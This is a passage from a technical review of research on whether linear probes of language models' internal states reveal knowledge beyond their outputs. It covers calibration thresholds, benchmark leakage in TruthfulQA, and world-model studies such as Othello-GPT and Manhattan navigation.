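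P(True) was the best external score in every setting of the main study, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) works well for it. The models could often recognise an answer as correct when asked about it, even though they were unlikely to produce it. This gap is between two kinds of output, so detecting it doesn't require a probe. The Qwen run used fewer answers and only one model of that size, so it can't show whether larger models have less hidden knowledge.

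More surprisingly, in 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 random samples. These questions are among the 56 percent for which every sampled answer was wrong. Gekhman and colleagues regard this as perfect knowledge that the model almost never expresses.

Another possible explanation is that the probe had partly learned to prefer answers that look like database entries. The right answers in its training set were the model's most probable answers and matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from a random sampling setting that makes unlikely words much more common. The right answers may therefore have looked more like database entries than the wrong ones did. The answers that the researchers added by hand also looked like database entries, so a probe with this preference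 would favour them. Researchers could test this directly by adding *wrong* names in database wording and measuring how often the probe ranks them first.

The gain in usable answers was also modest. Averaged over the three smaller models, picking one answer per question gave these results:

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2 |
| Most frequent random answer | 22.0 |
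| Highest probability | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0 |
| A perfect judge of the random answers | 44.3 |

Gemma had the largest gap in K but improved only from 23.2 to 23.7 percent when the probe replaced probability for picking answers. K gives equal weight to every pair, including those with wrong answers that the model would hardly ever write, whereas picking an answer depends only on which answer ranks first. The comparison also leaves out P(True), the strongest external score. The 32 percent figure does not measure what a user could obtain, because someone has to supply the right answer before the probe can choose it.

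A gap between a model's internal states and its answers seems likely for rare facts, since the model may have stored something from a fact without seeing it often enough to reproduce it. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check this in *LUMOS* because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. They report that rare facts were 84 percent separable in the internal states, while the models expressed them correctly only 54 percent of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models. The first figure is a probe's success and the second is a share of correct answers, so the 30-point difference does not measure the amount of hidden knowledge.

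*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar pattern with numbers. A linear model trained on a language model's internal states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some estimates were still more accurate than the written answers when the linear model was trained only on other statistics, so the training examples cannot have supplied those values directly.

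### A trained probe against untrained scores

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 labelled questions but did not train the three external scores. This is the main weakness of the design, because a fair test would train one decoder on the internal states and another on the outputs. A small classifier on the output probabilities could learn, for instance, how much weight to give P(True) when the answer itself is improbable, or how to correct for the models' bias towards famous names.

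K depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the gaps here can't be explained by a badly placed cut-off between right and wrong, a common rival explanation on yes-or-no tasks. Errors that vary from one answer to the next do change the ranking, and these are the errors that training could correct.

Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because some internal score might do better than their linear probe. This is true of the internal side, but the best of three external scores is also a lower bound, so the difference between the two may be too large or too small. Their definition requires a comparison with every possible external score, which nobody could carry out. Taken literally, those scores would include a program that recognises the question and looks up the answer in an encyclopedia. The definition needs to limit which scoring methods are allowed, for example to a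 family of permitted predictors, as in Xu and colleagues' account of usable information. The same limit should apply to internal and external scores.

Several studies of error detection have come closer to a fair comparison. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined output-side information into one detector and then added the internal states. This raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. The identifier alone already gave an AUC of 0.98 for Qwen on that task, which left little room for improvement. All four gains were statistically significant.

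Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of the output removed an average of 60 percent of a probe's signal across 14 models. The methods tested could not recover the rest from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes of small models' internal states with features of the prompt, including the question's category. The internal states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over all items but worsened them by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects, and both differences were within the noise. The paper argues that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world, whereas its states must encode whether to refuse, since the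 model makes that decision.

These results make it doubtful that gaps as large as 57 percent would remain if a classifier were also trained on the output probabilities. They are not conclusive, because they mostly concern whether a given answer is an error, while Gekhman and colleagues rank many answers to one question. The missing experiment is to train that classifier on the same 2,000 questions and compute K again.

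### Where the signal sits and how far it carries

A probe's result also depends on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models answer freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Earlier work had mostly read the last token of the prompt or of the reply. Orgad and colleagues read the model's internal state at the part that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".

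The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began, and peaked at the answer itself. The early signal can't concern a particular answer, because the model hasn't written one yet. It more likely reflects whether the model can handle the question at all. The table gives AUCs for two models on a trivia quiz, a test of which person a pronoun refers to (Winobias) and mathematics problems:

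| Model and task | Best output score | Probe at last token | Probe at answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b, trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b, trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The choice of token reversed some comparisons. On trivia, probing only the last token would have made Mistral's output appear more informative than its internal states. Output scores also improved in several cases when the researchers computed them at the answer, and for Llama the probe's lead on trivia was then only 0.04. As in Gekhman and colleagues' study, only the probe learned from labelled examples.

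Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question. The largest gains came where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave many different ones. These gains are partly due to how the questions were grouped. If a group contains only questions on which the most frequent answer is wrong, choosing that answer always fails, and even a mediocre probe looks good by comparison. On questions that the models mostly got right, the probe added very little.

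In another of their tests, probes could predict from the internal state behind a single answer whether repeated sampling would produce many different answers, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67. So the states reflect uncertainty more clearly than confident error. This fits what Liu and colleagues found about disagreements, and it is some evidence against the idea that a model that repeats a falsehood typically represents the truth internally.

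If models had one general representation of truth, a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general truth direction. The measure counted an AUC of 0.4 as 0.6, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so even chance results tended to land above 0.5. The probes also rarely did better on a new task than a score computed from the logits. When probes did transfer, it was mostly between similar tasks, such as from one factual recall task to another or between commonsense reasoning tasks.

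An earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), found that probes for hallucination, meaning made-up content, in text that a model writes from a given source also failed to transfer. It suggests that each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks at once could bring out a common signal. The other possibility it raises is that no common signal exists. Orgad and colleagues prefer the view that models have several task-specific representations of truth. But probes that learned dataset quirks would also fail to transfer, and such quirks are common in the datasets that researchers use to study truth.

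### A reversed result and a leaky benchmark

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used about 50 questions to compute the average difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their states lie along that direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported large gains over the model's own log-probabilities. The abstract of the current version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reports that the direction does worse than the best output baseline with lettered answer options in all 36 comparisons, with the benchmark TruthfulQA as the exception. The earlier gains are therefore no longer evidence of hidden knowledge.

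The probe was compared with a new, lettered baseline. The original baseline showed the model one candidate answer at a time and averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, a score that depends heavily on how common the wording is. Qwen-2.5-7B scored only 48 percent this way on a set of four-option school science questions. The lettered baseline lists the options as A, B, C and D and compares the model's scores for the letters, so the model can weigh the options against each other and their wording matters less. The answers were already available from the model's output when the questions were asked in this usual way.

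Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, need careful interpretation because it is possible to score well without seeing the questions. In its original multiple-choice form, some wrong options paraphrase each other, and two options with the same meaning can't both be the single right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree built on such tricks could in theory reach 79.6 percent with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer, similar in length and format where possible.

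In the new version, an answer's style still helps reveal whether it is right. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negations. Without the question, it told right from wrong answers 68.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this is partly natural, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no". Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the answers alone and reached 83 percent. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model can often recognise a false claim from the answer itself without relying on style.

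A probe trained on TruthfulQA answers can pick up the same stylistic cues, and some classifiers do. Namjoo and colleagues wrote a test set in which the false answers contain the negations and hedges, and the true ones are plain assertions. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7 percent of it right, far worse than guessing. After training on a subset of 476 pairs with most of these cues removed, it got 45 percent right. Until Armstrong and colleagues' direction passes a similar test, its success on TruthfulQA could be due to the style of the answers as easily as to their truth.

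## Probes on tasks with exactly known answers

Testing a truth probe on trivia depends on someone's judgement of which answers are right, and the wrong answers may also differ from the right ones in style. On TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction computed from the answers alone kept 96 percent of the accuracy. In logic and arithmetic, fixed rules decide which answer is right. Researchers can also build wrong answers from the same words or numbers as the right ones, so that a classifier that sees only the answers cannot tell which are right.

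### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave each of their 600 arguments (30 forms in 20 subject areas) two candidate conclusions. One follows from the premises, and the other is a foil, a copy with a single change that stops it from following. In 527 foils the change reverses a claim, as adding "not" would. Another 46 replace one named thing with another, and 27 swap two parts of the sentence, such as "application" and "module" in "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested". The model is given the premises and one candidate, and has to answer with only YES or NO.

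Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so got exactly half of them right. It also answered YES to 503 further foils generated by simple rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

A linear probe on the states of layer 18 had an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument that were not in its training data. With the usual cut-off, it classified 89.8 percent of the conclusions correctly. Probes on the first four layers got no higher than 0.60, and the AUC levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues take this gradual rise as evidence that the model computes a verdict. The evidence is weak, because the probe reads the position where the answer will appear. A cue in the wording also has to reach that position through the attention layers, so it could produce the same rise.

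The written answer was YES for every question, but the margin between YES and NO had an AUC of 0.887. All 1,200 margins were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer switches from YES to NO.

### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, a new threshold for the margin, on 29 forms of argument and applied it to the thirtieth, rotating through all 30. They compared this with other ways of getting better answers from the same model:

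| Method (Qwen3-0.6B) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 50.0 |
| One fitted threshold | 81.0 |
| Threshold at the median margin | 81.0 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4 |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning | 90.2 |
| Probe | 89.8 |

The fitted threshold was about 2.9 logits. Using the median margin as the threshold needs no labels, but it works only because half of the conclusions are valid and the experimenter knows this, and it can't be used with a single question. An older method estimates a model's preference for YES by replacing the content of the question with meaningless placeholders. It reached only 55.9 percent accuracy, because the estimate varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. A threshold fitted for one phrasing of the question reached only 63 to 75 percent accuracy on phrasings with a very different offset.

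Worked examples had mostly the same effect as the fitted threshold. On the 1,120 questions that Villuri and colleagues compared with and without the examples, the mean margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did reorder some questions, as the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79. But because they mainly centred the margins, the rise in accuracy from 50 to 81 percent does not by itself show that four examples taught the model any logic.

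Written reasoning raised accuracy above the highest level that any threshold on the original margins could reach. Villuri and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens add computation. The accuracy with reasoning is close to the probe's, but that doesn't mean the reasoning recovered the information the probe used.

Training the model to follow instructions did not cause the preference for YES. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES almost every time, with margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUC of 0.91. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had margins centred near zero and was right 91.4 percent of the time.

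### Larger models and other prompts

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply, correct (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice, correct (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Fitted threshold, correct (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Villuri and colleagues present the rise from 84.8 to 94.2 percent at 8B as a success for calibration. But as described earlier, forced choice alone brings this model to 94.3 percent. With this prompt, the threshold therefore explains a very large failure in the smallest model and essentially nothing in the other two.

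Other prompts can produce the same failure in larger models. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset of the margins grew (rank correlation −0.93). The AUC of the margin varied much less than accuracy. Shifts in the threshold accounted for most of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt. For the 4B model, correcting the threshold in each configuration cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 to 2.2 points.

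The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. These configurations produced the reversed rankings mentioned earlier, and their accuracy stayed at about 50 percent even with a fitted threshold.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappears as models get larger. In the smallest model, the distance between valid and invalid conclusions along the direction the model uses to choose between YES and NO was 75 percent of the distance along the probe's direction. At 4B the two distances were equal. The remaining advantages of 0.010 and 0.008 are only just distinguishable from zero.

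The probe correctly answered 52 (63.4 percent) of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher than the model's, at 95.0 percent against 93.2, so it must have got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Villuri and colleagues describe the remaining gap as concealment that no repair of the output could remove, but they compared the probe with the logits of only two tokens and did not train a classifier on the other logits.

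A probe trained only on a model's errors on yes-or-no questions could find the right answer by reversing the model's choice, since that choice is always wrong. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by training on all the questions from other forms of argument. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on errors, but the answer had about 50 possible values. In one setting the probe recovered the right value from the last layer on 73.9 percent of errors, 37 times the rate of guessing, which reversal can't explain.

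### Taking away the premises

A conclusion can seem true or false without its premises. To see how much this helped the probe, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, or replaced them with those of another argument, and trained new probes on the resulting states:

| States from | Probe AUC |
|---|---|
| Correct premises | 0.962 |
| No premises | 0.817 |
| Another argument's premises | 0.828 |

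On foils made by negating a sentence, a probe with no access to the premises still reached 0.933, and most of the 600 main foils reverse a claim in this way. Without the premises, the probe had nothing to check a conclusion against, so much of its success had nothing to do with logic. On foils that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom, it reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. That gap is the best evidence in the study that the model checks conclusions against premises. The study reports this test only for the probe, so plausibility may also account for much of the margin's 0.887.

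Their second task prevents a probe from telling true statements from false ones by the stated position alone. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a few moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true final position of some other path with the same number of moves. A probe that saw only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

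This design also guards against a subtler shortcut, in which a linear probe adds separate scores for the moves and the stated position. Every path and every position occurs equally often in true and false pairs, so the average total would be the same for both. The probe can succeed only if the states contain something that depends on the path and the position together.

| Maze task | Model | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
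|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.6B | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.6B | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On short paths, the probe's advantage was 0.118, larger than on the logic task. The margin was only slightly better than chance, so no threshold could have helped much. The model's problem on this task, the cleaner of the two, therefore looks much less like a good ranking with a bad cut-off. Qwen3-1.7B fits that description better. It was right 52.5 percent of the time, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9 percent.

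On longer paths, Villuri and colleagues conclude only that there was nothing a linear probe could detect, and their caution is justified. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied whether probes can find a digit that the model has copied from a word problem to the last token of the prompt. Merin made ten versions of each problem that differed only in that digit. A probe that could compare the ten versions identified the digit 79 to 97 percent of the time on average, depending on the model. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it 12 to 27 percent of the time, where guessing gives 10 percent. More training helped, but even 45,000 questions raised the figure to no more than 52 percent. Since the digit was present throughout, a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent when the prompts vary in many other ways.

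### Where the threshold account stops

A constant offset can't change the order of the margins, so it can't explain the probe's advantages of 0.076 and 0.118 in the 0.6B model or the ranking gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found for facts.

An offset that changes from one question to the next, however, can lower the AUC even when every valid conclusion has a higher margin than its foil. Suppose the margins for one argument are 5 for the valid conclusion and 4 for the foil, and for another argument 2 and 1. When all four are pooled, the first foil outranks the second valid conclusion, and the AUC drops to 3/4. A probe unaffected by whatever raises both margins for the first argument would score 1 without containing any more information about validity. Villuri and colleagues pool their questions, so part of the probe's advantage could come from this. Comparing the margins of the two conclusions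 within each argument would show whether it does.

This explanation doesn't work for facts either, because Gekhman and colleagues already compared answers to the same question. Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. They show this for verdicts on single conclusions in two larger models, and it may well be true elsewhere, but their threshold correction can't establish it for rankings of facts.

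### Comparing numbers in two notations

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. With mixed notation and one worked example, they were right 50 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger model whose internal states are not public, was right 94 percent of the time.

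Yuchi and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. The first predicts the logarithm of a number from the state at its last token. For Mistral-7B its typical error was about 2.3 percent on their artificial questions and 19 percent on numbers in scientific papers. A probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, so a single scale for size covers both only if the probe has seen both. The second probe reads the last token of the question and predicts which number is larger. It was right at least 93 percent of the time in every model:

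| Model | Written answer (%) | Probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned with probe's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
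| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The probe may have made the comparison itself. The number a is larger than b exactly when log a − log b is above zero, and a linear probe can do that subtraction if both logarithms are readable at the last token. They quite likely are, since Merin found that an ordinary probe reads both numbers of an addition with 96 to 100 percent accuracy when prompts differ only in their numbers, as these do. Yuchi and colleagues infer that four of the seven models do compare the numbers, because in those models the second probe was much better at telling close numbers apart than a subtraction of the first probe's estimates. That's possible, but they trained the second probe directly on comparisons, which would help it with close numbers even if the model represented only the two numbers and not their comparison.

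The written errors look a lot like the result of a badly placed threshold. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the number in the same position. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched completely to the other position. Five examples with alternating answer positions removed the bias in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2, much as four examples centred the margins of Qwen3-0.6B. They did not remove it in the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and all seven small models stayed near chance when the two numbers were very close. Yuchi and colleagues did not measure the margin, which here is the difference between the log-probabilities of writing the first and the second number. The margin's AUC would show how much of the failure was a preference for one position.

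The last two columns of the table come from a training experiment. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 8,000 comparisons, first in the ordinary way and then with a second term in the training loss:

total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The second term rewards internal states at a layer nine-tenths of the way through the network if the probe can decode the comparison from them. Average accuracy rose from 57.3 percent before training to 91.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 94.8 percent with the extra term. About half of the 3.2-point gain from the extra term came from the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen, and Llama-3.1 did slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

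Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The experiment can't quite show this, because the extra term also gives the model a second signal from the same labels, and another way of using the labels twice might have helped as much. The middle column may be more informative. The probes learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the models had seen only one example before answering. Once the models were trained on the same 8,000, the average gap between probe and written answer shrank from 39 points to 5. Some of that change must come from the models learning to compare, so it doesn't show that they had the ability all along. But the original gap was clearly between trained probes and models that hadn't been trained on the task.

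Counting is another task with exact answers. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B always wrote 8. A probe predicted the true count almost perfectly from every layer after the embeddings, and in the logit lens 8 first became the top prediction after one late feed-forward layer. Venkatesh concludes that this layer overwrites a correct count. But the 13 training prompts differed only in the number of repeated words, so each count corresponded to one prompt length. A probe that read the position of the last token would score just as well. Adding filler text of varying length before the list would separate count from position.

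### Questions about cause and effect

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report one of the widest gaps in accuracy between a probe and written answers. They used 80 questions from the causal reasoning benchmark CLadder, all based on stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In writing, nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the answer supported by the story for 35 to 53 percent of the questions. A probe trained on questions that agree with common sense gave that answer for at least 97 percent.

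Ding and Zhang took the more probable of YES and NO as each model's answer. They never computed how well the margin between the two ranks the questions, so the study has no margin baseline. They applied the logit lens to earlier layers and found it near chance, but there too they counted only which answer was more probable. Several of their models seem to behave like Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered YES to every question, and Mistral-7B answered YES to 95 percent, although YES was right for just under half.

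In an appendix, Ding and Zhang fitted a slope and a threshold to the YES–NO log-odds of Qwen2.5-7B. They rejected the result as degenerate because a single threshold, about 6 units below zero, separated their calibration questions perfectly. Perfect separation is what one would hope to see if the model ranks the answers well but the cut-off is in the wrong place. The result hints at what a margin baseline might have found, but the fit was never tested on a balanced set of new questions.

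Changing the form of the question also improved the model's output. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 percent of the time when asked whether one thing causes another, and 99 percent of the time when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow seems always to have been option A, so the higher score could reflect a preference for the first option rather than show that the answer was available without a probe.

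A bigger problem, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge, is that the labels in the main experiment partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe might succeed by recognising the format. They therefore built a stricter test with six kinds of item, some with a direct cause and others with only a correlation or a shared cause. For both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe and the written answers were right on every item. There is therefore no gap between the two on this test, although Ding and Zhang write that the gap survives it. The original 80 questions may still show a real gap, but the evidence for it depends on the labels that the test was meant to replace.

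### When the model writes its own conclusion

In all these tests the model chooses from a few fixed answers. In most work on hidden knowledge it writes freely, and the text itself can reveal whether an answer is right. Villuri and colleagues asked their models to write the conclusion of each argument, had two large language models grade the results, and trained probes to predict the grades. They also trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. On new material from the 4B model, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under the strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Combining the features with the probe did not improve the result. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and incomplete conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

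The way researchers label answers can also produce a signal. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion, 15.7 percent passed, compared with 5.5 percent under the strict grading. Keyword labels depend partly on surface features of the answer, so any state that reflects those features will predict the labels, and a probe trained on them can work on new arguments too. With these labels, the probe and the ten features did about equally well (0.856 and 0.870). Before the model had begun its answer, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe.

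Studies of factual answers have found similar results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the length of a reply is often as good a sign of made-up content as more elaborate methods are, because replies with made-up content tend to be longer. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) compared a detector that uses internal signals with classifiers that read only the question, the answer and any supporting passage. On familiar datasets, the text classifiers scored within a few points of the detector.

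Probes sometimes outperform text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what abilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79 percent of the time, and the stronger text classifiers about 62 percent. This shows that a probe can pick up more than the wording cues that simple classifiers learn. It isn't evidence about hidden answers, because the probes predicted a property of the request.

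Exact labels don't help if the model has already written the answer before the probe reads its states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used logic questions whose answers a truth table can check, and at first read the model's states just before the final-answer line. By then, the model had stated the correct conclusion in 56 percent of the replies. A new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from replies that had not yet given an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On a second set of questions, the probe scored the correct reply above the wrong reply to the same question 74 percent of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of what the probe detected was also in the text.

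## Models followed during training: when internal structure and behaviour appear

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one to see whether the information a probe reads was there before the model could answer correctly. Tests on the finished model can't show this. Researchers often train small models from scratch on artificial data so that they know the true state of the world behind the data and everything the model has seen.

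### Reading a board from a list of moves

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a world state in BART and T5, two models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned the models on transcripts of text-adventure games and trained probes to read facts such as whether a chest was empty. The probes got every fact about an object right 95 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a model that was not first trained on ordinary text. The probes got the complete state of a game right only about half the time.

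*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on board-game moves instead of ordinary text. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares such as "A4", with no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. The rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not just memorised games.

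A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, little better than the 27 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, but still more than 25 percent on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have occurred in training, so this is strong evidence that the predictions depend on the internal board.

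The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe on the same model from 75 to 99.6 percent. Because the turn changes with every move, a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whether the turn is odd or even. That combination is an exclusive or, which a linear classifier can't compute. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's internal states also changed its predicted moves as intended, with 0.10 errors per position.

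The model probably has more than one way of finding legal moves. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues could often read the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, but editing the model's internal board still changed its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learn the layout of the board.

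### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can make nearly perfect predictions without keeping track of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

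Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan. They trained transformers on routes written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and some from random walks. Vafa and colleagues then tested each model in two ways:

- **Compression:** two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The score is the share of such pairs for which the model agrees.
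- **Distinction:** two different situations should allow different continuations. The score is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces.

A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 percent.

| Training routes | Legal next turns (%) | Probe finds intersection (%) | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
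| With simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes could nearly always identify the current intersection, but the models' continuations often depended on the route taken to reach it. These findings are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two routes to the same intersection leave different internal states, and the model's continuation can depend on that difference as well as on the location.

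Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The shortest-path model completed 99 percent of its routes without detours, but only 66 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk model still completed 97 percent of its routes when they replaced half of its turns at random. It coped best with detours even though its map was the strangest, so a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model will break down. The 1 percent threshold may partly explain this, since a wrong turn with a probability of 2 percent counts as a failure but will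 rarely matter when the model follows its most probable turn.

The training data made a similar difference in Othello. On the same two tests, the model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as its games included detours.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a model falls back on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

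F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

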